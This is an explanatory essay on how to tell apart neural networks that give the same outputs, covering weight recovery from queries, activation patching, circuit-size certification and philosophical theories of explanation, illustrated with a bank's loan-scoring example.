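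Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom of this kind two-layer linear networks have, and found that in general it is almost unlimited. For a network that had learned to place items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made the items' hidden-layer values form an elephant when plotted as points, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

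They also distinguish solutions that compute the same function for every possible input from solutions that agree only on the training data. Suppose that all the bank's past customers had savings of exactly one third of their income. A network that computes 2 × income + savings and one that computes 7/3 × income would give every past customer the same score. But a new applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 45 would score 105 with the first and 70 with the second. These networks are not functionally equivalent, and the auditor could tell them apart with that one application.

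The distinction also applies to networks with ReLU units. Some changes preserve the output for every input: reordering the neurons in a layer, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and altered its hidden layer until its values for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. They required only that the network give every training image the same label as before. Its scores and its labels for new images could change, so a tester with enough queries might tell it from the original.

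Their proofs show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. The digit network, trained from small random weights, developed a hidden layer that reflected the structure of the task. Equivalent networks with unusual internal structure are easy to construct, but ordinary training may seldom produce them.

### What can differ when the outputs never do

Functionally equivalent networks give the same outputs, but they can still differ in ways that show when something other than the input changes.

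Random noise in the weights is one such change. Braun and colleagues prove that when noise affects only the inputs of a linear network, the expected error depends only on the overall function, so it is the same for equivalent networks. When noise affects the weights, the expected error grows with the size of the hidden-layer values and of the output weights, which vary between equivalent networks. For example, a "magnified" version of the copying network could hold ten times the applicant's income and savings, (300, 200), in its hidden layer and have output weights of 0.2 and 0.1. It would also give her a score of 80. If each output weight gets a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, her score in the copying network typically moves by about 3.6 points and practically never reaches 100. In the magnified network it typically moves by about 36 points, and the bank approves her about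 29 per cent of the time.

Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern in their digit networks. After changes that left a network's function exactly the same, such as rescaling, adding neurons or duplicating them, test error rose faster as they added noise to the weights. Duplicating neurons did less harm than the other changes because some of the noise averaged out. In practice, this kind of noise can come from rounding a model's weights to save memory, for example.

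Further training can also separate models that were equivalent before it. Suppose the bank decides that the refused applicant should have scored 100, and gives the copying network and the summing network one identical step of gradient descent, which shifts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With a step size of 0.0001 and half the squared error as the loss, the copying network's rule becomes roughly 2.37 × income + 1.25 × savings, and the summing network's becomes roughly 2.41 × income + 1.35 × savings. Before the update, an auditor could have tested both networks on every possible application and found no difference. A man with an income of 10 and savings of 60, for example, scored 80 with both. After the update, he scores about 98.5 with the copying network, which refuses him, and about 104.9 with the summing network, which approves him.

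If the bank raised its threshold from 100 to 110, it would have to change one number in the weighted-sum program but about 525 million entries in the lookup program's table. A memory fault that corrupted one table entry would produce the wrong answer for one kind of application, whereas a similar fault in the weighted-sum program could affect applicants of every kind.

### Do trained networks find different algorithms?

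All these differences were put there on purpose. Separate training runs might also arrive at different algorithms on their own. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely on modular addition, the task of adding two numbers a and b and giving the remainder after dividing by some n. On a clock face, for example, n is 12, so 8 + 7 comes to 3.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned this task in two distinct ways, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In each, the network places the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, 3 sits at 90 degrees and 7 at 210. To add them, the Clock adds the angles to get 300 degrees, which is 10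 o'clock. The Pizza treats the two positions as arrows from the centre and averages them. The result points halfway between them, at 150 degrees, and later layers turn that into the answer 10. Sums with the same answer can produce different arrows. 11 + 11 also comes to 10, but its arrow points the opposite way, at 330 degrees. For 2 + 8, which comes to 10 as well, the arrows cancel and leave no direction to read, so the network needs further circles with the numbers spaced differently.

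If that account were right, networks trained on the same data would give the same answers by different algorithms. Two 2025 papers dispute it. McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one more abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, only 10 has remainders of 3 and 10. Similarly but less exactly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a band of positions on one circle, and the network picks the answer on which the bands overlap. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are like two programs that run the same search but store the list differently.

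Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the Clock occurs in practice. They examined a group of neurons in each of two networks released by Zhong's team, a Clock and a Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc, the shape expected of the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the supposed Clock and Pizza designs were almost indistinguishable by their measures. A simpler design, which fed the two numbers into the network side by side instead of adding their positions first, produced a doughnut shape. They treat the disc as a flattened doughnut and count all the designs as one family.

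This weakens the best-known example of trained networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms. The equivalence argument still holds, since it requires only that different computations are possible, but it matters less in practice if training nearly always produces the same one. Someone who knew the task and the training method could then guess the mechanism with some confidence, based on networks whose internals researchers had already studied rather than on the outputs of the one in question.

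Whether two models compute a boundary differently also depends on how finely one describes the computation. The disc and the doughnut count as the same at one level of detail but not at another. Richardson and colleagues make a similar choice when they set aside Pylyshyn's standard as too strict for comparing brains with transformers and propose a looser one based on features such as trial and revision.

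Modular addition is unusual because researchers can show that two networks give exactly the same answers. With n = 59, as in the 2025 experiments on these shapes, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so any two networks that get them all right are equivalent in their answers. For most tasks, researchers can show only that models are about equally accurate. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each procedure they built 100 transformers, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Two such models could disagree on as many as 8 per cent of lists, so a tester might tell them apart by their answers alone.

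Systems that agree on ordinary inputs can differ more widely on altered ones. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training data, it predicts people's choices better than models designed for those tasks. Yet when researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still matched the choices people had made with the proper instructions. The researchers found this by editing the input and reading the output.

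## What would it take to establish how a model computes its decisions?

An auditor who sees only a bank's answers cannot distinguish between programs that give the same answer to every input. If he also knows what sort of program the bank runs, he can rule some out, and with strong enough assumptions he can narrow them down to one.

### Counting a machine's states

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. When the experimenter enters a symbol, the machine prints an output, and the symbol and the current state determine its next state. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine, even if the experimenter has several copies to test, because there is always another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results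 in some other one.

Suppose the auditor submits the same refused application 1,000 times and gets 1,000 refusals. The program may always refuse it, or it may count submissions and approve the 1,001st. More submissions cannot settle which, because a program that counts higher before approving would give the same results.

A program that first approves an application on its 1,001st submission needs at least 1,001 states to keep count. If the auditor knew that the bank's program had at most ten states, ten refusals in a row would be enough to show that it would refuse the same application however many times it was resubmitted. By then the program must have returned to an earlier state, so further submissions would only repeat the same refusals.

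Moore proved that a single experiment, if long enough, can identify a machine, apart from the names of its states, under three conditions. First, the experimenter must know how many states the machine has. Second, inputs must be able to take the machine from any state to any other, since otherwise an early input could make some states permanently unreachable. Third, no two states may respond alike to every sequence of inputs, since otherwise the machine could contain duplicate states that no input would reveal.

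The result is hard to use on real computers, because a kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states. It also applies only to a machine's states, which are its memory of earlier inputs. The weighted-sum, subtraction and lookup programs remember nothing from one applicant to the next, so each has one state, and by Moore's standard they are the same machine. The auditor therefore can't find out which arithmetic the bank's program uses without assuming something about that arithmetic.

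### Recovering weights from outputs

For a neural network, that assumption can be its architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the kind of unit. Suppose a bank's network scores applicants on income alone, using one ReLU unit, and computes 2 × ReLU(income − 10), with income in thousands of pounds. An auditor who can see the scores finds that they stay at 0 up to an income of 10 and then rise by 2 for every extra thousand. The bend shows him where the unit switches on, but he can't tell whether the network computes 2 × ReLU(income − 10) or 1 × ReLU(2 × income − 20), because both give every applicant the same score.

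A ReLU network's units can be rescaled without changing its outputs, but only by positive numbers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains that multiplying a unit's input by a negative number would swap the inputs that turn the unit on with those that turn it off, and the next layer cannot undo the swap. Researchers therefore count a network as recovered if the weights they find differ from the originals only by positive rescaling and the order of the units within each layer.

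*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that an observer can often work out the architecture and all the weights of a deep ReLU network from where its outputs bend. The bends caused by first-layer units lie on flat surfaces in the input space, and the equation of each surface gives one unit's weights, up to scale and sign. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which the outputs on part of the input space determine all the weights. They think this helps interpretation, because if no other network of the same design gives the same outputs, a feature found in its hidden layers is not one arbitrary choice among many.

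The hidden values of the copying and summing networks were arbitrary in this way, but those networks are linear. A ReLU unit bends the output at a particular place, and most ways of scrambling the hidden layer would move the bend.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weight settings. "Open" means that all sufficiently similar settings are identifiable too. The function of such a network can therefore vary in as many independent ways as the network has weights and biases, minus one for each hidden unit, whose scale is free. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, and its function can vary in seven independent ways.

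The theorem is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. It concerns most architectures, and does not show that most parameter settings, or most trained networks, are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks from which no unit can be removed without changing the function, but whose weights can still vary without changing it.

Much also depends on the assumption about architecture. Suppose a bank counts savings only up to a cap, and x is an applicant's savings as a fraction of the cap. A "shortfall" network computes how far her savings fall below the cap and subtracts that from the cap, which is ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)). An "excess" network subtracts any amount above the cap from her savings, which is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). If x is 0.3, the shortfall is 0.7 and the excess is 0, and both networks output 0.3. If x is 3, the shortfall is 0 and the excess is 2,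 and both output 1.

The shortfall network has two hidden layers and the excess network has one, so an auditor could tell them apart only if he knew the number of layers. The pair comes from *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026), which considers networks with inputs between 0 and 1 and excludes certain degenerate ones. Two of the remaining networks compute the same function exactly when a finite number of rewriting steps can turn one into the other. Each step applies an axiom of a logic in which statements can be partly true.

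The bank's auditor sees only "approved" or "refused", and until recently nobody had recovered a trained deep network from such labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) did so in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, for small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. They recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch on. Each reconstruction gave the same label as the original on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise rather than pictures, so the figure measures agreement across the input space more than agreement on the task.

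Still, no number of labels can determine a network's scores, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same linear function to each, changes no label. Ito and colleagues assume that the observer knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as inputs, and is querying a fully connected ReLU network that runs at high precision. A language model does not meet several of these conditions, since it accepts only text broken into tokens and includes attention layers, which the proofs do not cover.

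When the conditions hold, an auditor can combine a model's outputs with an assumption to recover the same parameters that white-box access would provide. The auditor must still find out what those parameters do.

### Swapping values inside the model

He could ask counterfactual questions about the model's internal values instead of its inputs. Activation patching does this in three steps:

1. Run the model on one input, the donor, and record the value of some internal part.
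2. Run the model on another input, the base, but replace the value of that part with the recorded one. Let everything downstream compute as usual.
3. Compare the output with the output of an ordinary run on the base input.

The base can be the refused applicant, who has an income of 30 and savings of 20, and the donor can be someone with the same income but savings of 50. The copying network computes its score as 2 × its first hidden unit + its second. The summing network, whose first hidden unit holds income plus savings, computes 2 × its first unit − its second. Both networks give the base applicant a score of 80 and the donor 110.

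| | Copying network | Summing network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values, base | 30, 20 | 50, 20 |
| Hidden values, donor | 30, 50 | 80, 50 |
| Score with the donor's first unit | 80, refused | 140, approved |
| Score with the donor's second unit | 110, approved | 50, refused |
| Score with both | 110, approved | 110, approved |

These networks give the same output for every application, but one swap distinguishes them. The result for each network is a counterfactual of the same form as the bank's original explanation. If the first hidden unit had held the value it holds for the donor, and the rest of the hidden layer had stayed the same, the summing network would have approved the applicant, while the copying network would still have refused her.

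An interchange intervention uses the same swap to test a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Suppose an inspector believes that the network's first hidden unit holds the applicant's income. She writes a simple program with a variable called "income", performs the swap on that variable and on the network's first unit, and checks whether the program and the network give the same decision. The donor and the base have equal incomes, so her program still outputs a refusal. The copying network gives the same decision, but the summing network does not. Researchers repeat this test on many pairs of base and donor, and call the share of pairs on which the two decisions match the interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 1 over all possible pairs means that the program's variable and the network's unit are interchangeable as far as the output goes.

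### How much evidence a claim needs

In larger models the same swap works for some inputs and fails for others, so a few successes don't prove much. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, set out how much evidence a claim about a mechanism requires. Take a claim that is true of a network, and consider all the mechanisms for which it would be false. Some of them would produce results very like the real network's. The information distance is the evidence that one trial provides, on average, against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available actions as well as possible:

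D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on action a. KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, in this case those of the results that the two mechanisms produce. (The minimum is strictly a greatest lower bound.)

If D* is zero, a procedure that asserts the claim at most 5 per cent of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5 per cent of the time when it is true, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, a procedure that always asserts the claim when it is true needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average to do so, where α is the permitted rate of asserting the claim when it is false. With α at 5 per cent and D* at 0.01, the minimum average is about 300 trials.

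The first hidden unit responds to savings in the summing network but not in the copying network. Both networks produce the same result for every application, so an experiment that only submits applications cannot distinguish them.

Recording internal activity helps distinguish a noisier pair of systems. In one, four units feed back into one another, and in the other, signals pass only forward along a chain. Two steps after an input, the outputs of both have exactly the same probabilities, so trials that set the input and read the output at that moment provide no evidence about feedback. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 between the two systems in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four. The limit on input-output trials is specific to that delay, as He and colleagues point out, and another measurement would remove it.

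Recording a network's units without intervening on them can also fail to show how it computes. In another set of networks, the experimenters could not record two of the units. Each unit had a fidelity, which measures how reliably it does its job, and the other units' activity depended on those two only through the product of their fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply to 0.32. An experiment that sets one of the unrecorded units by hand can distinguish the two pairs.

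### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The same study applies interchange interventions to 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each has six hidden units and has learned to report, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In each test, a network reads three digits (the base), has some of its hidden values replaced with those from a run on another three digits (the donor), and then reads three more. If the base is 101, the donor 100 and the remaining digits 010, the full base sequence has three 1s and the donor's has two, so the swap succeeds if the network answers "even". There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 such combinations, few enough to try them all.

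He and colleagues define the circuit size as the smallest number of units whose swap succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three, and one had four. No one could have found this difference from the networks' answers, which were identical.

They found something similar in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The donor prompt repeats the other name, so its correct continuation is "John". They swap attention heads, which move information between words. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and the swap needs three to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. It needs only two in each of five models with the same architecture that another team trained from different random seeds. In each of those five, exactly one of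 the 10,296 possible pairs of heads is enough.

The random seed doesn't explain all of this, because the five models also share a training recipe that differs from OpenAI's. When the required success rate is 95 per cent, some of the five need two heads and others three, and this difference is due to the seed alone.

The circuit sizes also depend on the cutoff. One of the five models was examined at several points in training, and its circuit at the 95 per cent level went from two heads to three and back, while its accuracy on the task hardly changed. The size changed only because the best pair of heads fell below the cutoff and then rose above it again. A circuit of three units may hold the same information as a circuit of two, spread more widely, so a difference in size does not by itself show a difference in algorithm.

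The audits of larger models were closer to what an outside inspector would have to do. They covered seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, on three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, capitals of countries, and multiple-choice questions. The researchers first searched for promising sets of heads. Before running the test, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough at the 90 per cent level" and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Every certified set then passed the same threshold on fresh prompts.

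The procedure guards against a common mistake, in which researchers estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept a claim about that rate if the estimate supports it. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the estimate still supported it 38 per cent of the time on 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time on 2,000.

To show that a task needs at most three attention heads, an experimenter only has to find one set of three that works. Showing that no smaller set is enough means ruling out every smaller set, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions when it involved testing every pair of heads in a model. For six of the 16 combinations of model and task, He and colleagues certified both bounds and so determined the exact circuit size. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger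 model from the same family, although all three models are at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

These results show where the information that decides the answer sits just before the model gives it, but not how the heads got that information. The claims as stated are narrow, and the statistics are sound for them.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for more than the location of a computation and found too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained networks small enough that they could list and check every possible explanation of each. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

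They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matches the unit's activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to test which parts of the network could be carrying it out. They tried two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. They define two explanations as conflicting if the explanations describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, and most of the 159 conflict with one another.

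As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm in one place. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed the task.

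Interventions could resolve some of this ambiguity. For a second exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them differ only at the output unit, which receives signals P and Q from the layer below. One interprets the unit as "not P", and the other as "Q and not P". These agree unless P and Q are both false, which happens for none of the four possible inputs. An interchange intervention could produce that combination by taking P from one run and Q from another, and the two interpretations would then predict different outputs. The circuit-first method counts both because it checks only whether an interpretation matches the activity that ordinary inputs produce.

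Interventions leave some ambiguity, because all 159 results of the algorithm-first method passed every interchange test. Several groups of units can carry the same intermediate value, and the network can carry the intermediate values of more than one algorithm.

### What the inspector still knows

Unlike the auditor, Méloux and colleagues know every weight of their network and can calculate every activation, but they still have no unique way to summarise the computation as a simpler algorithm. Finding one circuit or algorithm that fits therefore doesn't justify calling it "the circuit" or "the algorithm". White-box evidence is still stronger than black-box evidence, because the swaps distinguish the copying network from the summing one.

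Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. They cite a dispute over a method that swaps patterns spread across many units. Critics objected that such swaps can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict and control the network's behaviour. That answer is enough for an engineer who wants to change what a model does, but it is less help to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, because a pathway that was dormant in her case played no part in the refusal.

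Another reply is to tighten the criteria. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough, because simplicity never singled out one candidate in their experiments, and a circuit isn't wrong just because it has one more unit than its rival. They have more hope for the full form of a theory called causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. They also allow that there may be no way to find a unique explanation, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They accept that large language models might behave differently from toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

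Sun and Toneva respond by asking an easier question, which is whether two models share an interpretation, without having to identify it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave its interpretation intact. They then compare the hidden layers of the variants and the originals, treating two layers as similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other. If variants of one model are no more similar to that model than to the other, the two models probably share an interpretation. On a scale from 0 to 1, their hand-built procedures for sorting a list scored 0.43 against one another on average, and 0.01 against the procedures for counting.

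They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on the sentences about Mary and John. Other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for these sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The method requires someone to have found a circuit first, so part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues describe still applies.

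Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that without one the notion of equivalence breaks down. The two loan networks show why the level matters. Swapping single units shows that they compute different things. But the summing network also contains the applicant's income, as the difference between its two hidden units. Swapping that difference while leaving savings alone has the same effect as swapping the copying network's first unit. Each hidden layer is a linear transformation of the other, so they are the same by Sun and Toneva's measure of similarity. The summing network therefore computes income plus savings at the level of single units, and keeps income and savings separate at the level of combinations of units.

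A claim that specifies its level can therefore be right or wrong even where thousands of explanations fit. A network with 85 working circuits can still have a definite smallest one, and He and colleagues certify claims about the smallest. Stating the parts, the swap and the required success rate in advance also lets others repeat the test and refute the claim. This is in line with the recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible work that *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports.

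Suppose a bank's program checks an applicant's postcode and income, then refuses her a loan. Someone who can watch the program run can tell which check refused her. Two inspectors could agree on this even if they drew different diagrams of the logic inside each check. If the bank replaced the program with a neural network trained to make the same decisions, both checks might be spread over the same units, and the inspectors would first have to agree on what counts as checking her income.

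## Does explaining a decision require knowing the mechanism?

At the bank that checks postcodes and incomes, an applicant with a listed postcode and an income of 30 gets the same refusal and the same counterfactuals whichever check comes first. Whether those counterfactuals explain her refusal depends on what an explanation must contain, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s.

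In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) repeats a well-known counterexample. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so John Jones avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't have been pregnant without them either.

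### What if things had been different?

James Woodward's interventionism (Woodward 1997) holds that an explanation must show how the outcome would change if the conditions changed, as well as why the outcome was to be expected. Woodward calls this answering "what if things had been different" questions. Explaining John Jones's case by the pills fails this test, since the outcome is the same whether or not he takes them.

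Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* defines causes in the same spirit. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the chosen set stays fixed. Not every change counts as an intervention. If an auditor wants to know whether income causes the bank's decision, his change has to meet four conditions:

1. It changes the income.
2. It alone determines the income, so whatever normally does so, such as the applicant's job, no longer has any influence.
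3. It affects the decision, if at all, only through the income.
4. It is statistically independent of anything else that affects the decision by another route.

A new job would fail the third condition if the applicant also had to move to another town, because her new postcode could affect the decision too. Typing a different income into a copy of her application meets all four conditions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think the causes of a computer's decisions are easier to find than those of natural phenomena because a tester can change the inputs and watch the output. On Woodward's theory, the auditor's queries are proper causal experiments on the model.

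An explanation also needs a generalisation, such as an equation, that relates the outcome to its causes and remains at least roughly true under some interventions. The generalisation can be very narrow. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that the generality that matters concerns other possible states of the same system, not other systems. So a rule that describes only one bank's model can explain that model's decisions.

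### Some of the causes or all of them

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, tests counterfactual explanations against Woodward's definition of a cause and concludes that they always give some causal information, but not necessarily all of it. If changing one feature reverses the decision while the others stay the same, that feature is a cause under this definition. If a counterfactual changes several features, Baron treats the group as a single variable and calls each member part of a cause. The applicant with the listed postcode would have got the loan with an unlisted postcode and an income of 40, so her postcode and her income were each part of a cause.

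Baron's definition is too broad. Suppose the bank's counterfactual also changes her marital status, which its program never reads. Changing all three features together still reverses the decision, so by this definition her marital status was part of a cause. Fernández-Loría and colleagues exclude such features by requiring that no smaller subset of the changes would reverse the decision, and Baron's guarantee needs the same condition.

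Baron also departs slightly from Woodward's definition by holding the other variables at their actual values, where Woodward allows any value. This applicant has an income of 30 and a listed postcode, and changing either one alone would not reverse the refusal. For Baron, then, neither feature caused the refusal by itself. With an income of 60, however, the postcode settles the decision, so it is a direct cause by Woodward's definition. Baron's verdict is about what would have changed this applicant's result, while Woodward's is about what the model responds to in general. Both verdicts are correct, and each is the same for the postcode-first and income-first programs.

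Counterfactuals aren't guaranteed to reveal every cause of a decision, because most methods look for the nearest counterfactual. In one of Baron's examples, Alex suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. The bank has designed its distance measure so that changing race always counts as a larger change than altering some other feature that would also reverse the decision. Alex therefore gets a list of true counterfactuals that doesn't include race. The effect of race would be even harder to detect if race mattered only in combination with income.

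Baron's remedy is to give applicants two lists. One contains the usual counterfactuals, chosen for their practical use. The other names every feature and combination of features that could have reversed the decision, and ends with a guarantee that there were no other causes. Baron admits that nobody has shown that compiling the second list is computationally feasible. A model with 20 features has 1,048,575 combinations to test, and testing each one may require trying many values.

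For the applicant with the listed postcode, the complete list would have one entry, that her postcode and her income were parts of a single cause. This is true whether the program checks postcode or income first, so even with complete causal information in Baron's sense, she can't tell which check refused her.

White and d'Avila Garcez also start from Woodward, but they reach a harsher verdict because they insist that an explanation include the generalisation. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a graduate who earns $32,000, and tells him that he would have got it on $35,000. This is compatible with a system that favours him a little more for every extra dollar, and with one that ignores all changes in his salary until it reaches $35,000. Perhaps $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual doesn't tell him how important his salary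 was, how its influence varies, or how it interacts with his education. They point out that physicists don't treat a list of such instances as an explanation but look for the equation behind them.

Their own method, CLEAR, looks for an equation that holds near one case. It creates many altered versions of the case, submits them to the model and finds actual counterfactuals. It then fits a regression equation to the model's outputs, including those for the counterfactuals, and compares the equation's predictions with the outputs. In one example, a neural network puts the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 at 26 per cent. If the person were married, the network would put it at 57 per cent. The equation predicts 61 per cent, so CLEAR reports an error of four percentage points.

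Mr Jones does need more than he was given, though "explain little" is an exaggeration. He has learned that his salary matters and that a particular figure would have been enough. That information is exact, whereas CLEAR's equation covers more cases but only approximately. More importantly, White and d'Avila Garcez are asking for more of the relation between inputs and outputs. CLEAR gets its equation from queries, so it can't show which check the postcode bank's program makes first.

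### Can a mathematical function have causes?

Woodward's definitions are about causes, but Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that a machine-learning model doesn't strictly have any. A model is a mathematical function fitted to data. It is also software, which many philosophers regard as abstract instructions that different machines can carry out. Electrical events in a machine running the model cause other electrical events, but the function itself isn't an event.

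Buijsman doesn't think this invalidates Woodward's approach. The output still depends on the input, in the sense that a different input could have given a different output. He finds that changes to a model's inputs can meet all four conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them.

Explanations run in one direction, but mathematical relations can be read both ways. People explain a loan refusal by a low income, not a low income by a refusal. But if a mother divides 23 strawberries equally among three children, each gets seven and two are left over, and one can also work back from these numbers to the total. Counterfactual methods make this problem worse because they start from a desired output and return an input. Someone could use them to argue that if the bank had approved the applicant, her income would have been 40. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model must process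 the input before it produces the output, so the output depends on the input and not the reverse.

That answer has an awkward consequence in the postcode bank case. The postcode-first and income-first programs compute the same function, but their instructions run in different orders. There is a fact about which check comes first if a model is its instructions, but not if it is its function. Buijsman uses both descriptions to conclude that models are abstract. The difference between them doesn't affect that conclusion, but it matters for what the applicant wants to know. In any case, her refusal wasn't abstract, because a particular computer ran a particular program on her application.

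### Parts and how they are organised

The best-known rival to interventionism comes from philosophers of biology and neuroscience. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. In a nerve cell, for example, the entities include channels in the membrane, and their activities include opening and closing. On this view, explaining how a system does something means describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised.

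Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that a model can predict a system's behaviour without explaining it. Ptolemy's model predicted where the planets would appear, but planets don't move in the circles upon circles it contained. People have built a machine that plays noughts and crosses out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and nobody thinks its blueprint explains how people play. Craver calls models that only reproduce inputs and outputs "phenomenal" models, or "complete black boxes". He also distinguishes an account of how a system might possibly work from an account of how it actually works. An auditor who had worked out the postcode bank's rule could write a program that made all the same decisions, but this would only show how the bank's program might work.

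Craver argues that this is more than a dispute over the word "explain", because knowing the mechanism lets people answer more of Woodward's questions, including what happens when the system itself changes. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees, which had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap in the floor. Three of the seven animals learned to push from the end further from the peanut. They kept doing so after Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless, so they had apparently learned a rule that worked without learning why it worked.

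Something similar could happen at the bank if both programs fetched incomes from a separate computer and that computer failed. The postcode-first program would still refuse everyone with a listed postcode, while the income-first program would get stuck on every application. Someone could predict this difference from the order of the checks, but not from the rule that describes the programs' decisions in normal conditions.

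Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanists' approach to neural networks. A researcher breaks the network's task into smaller operations, finds the parts that carry them out, and, where possible, puts the parts back together to see whether they do the job. His best example is work at OpenAI that traced how an image classifier detects curves. Early neurons respond to simple patterns of light and dark, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. The researchers then took a blank network, set its weights by hand to follow this design, and found that its curve detectors responded much like the original ones. Because they had worked out the design from the original network's weights, this is stronger evidence of how that network detects curves than a similar response alone would be.

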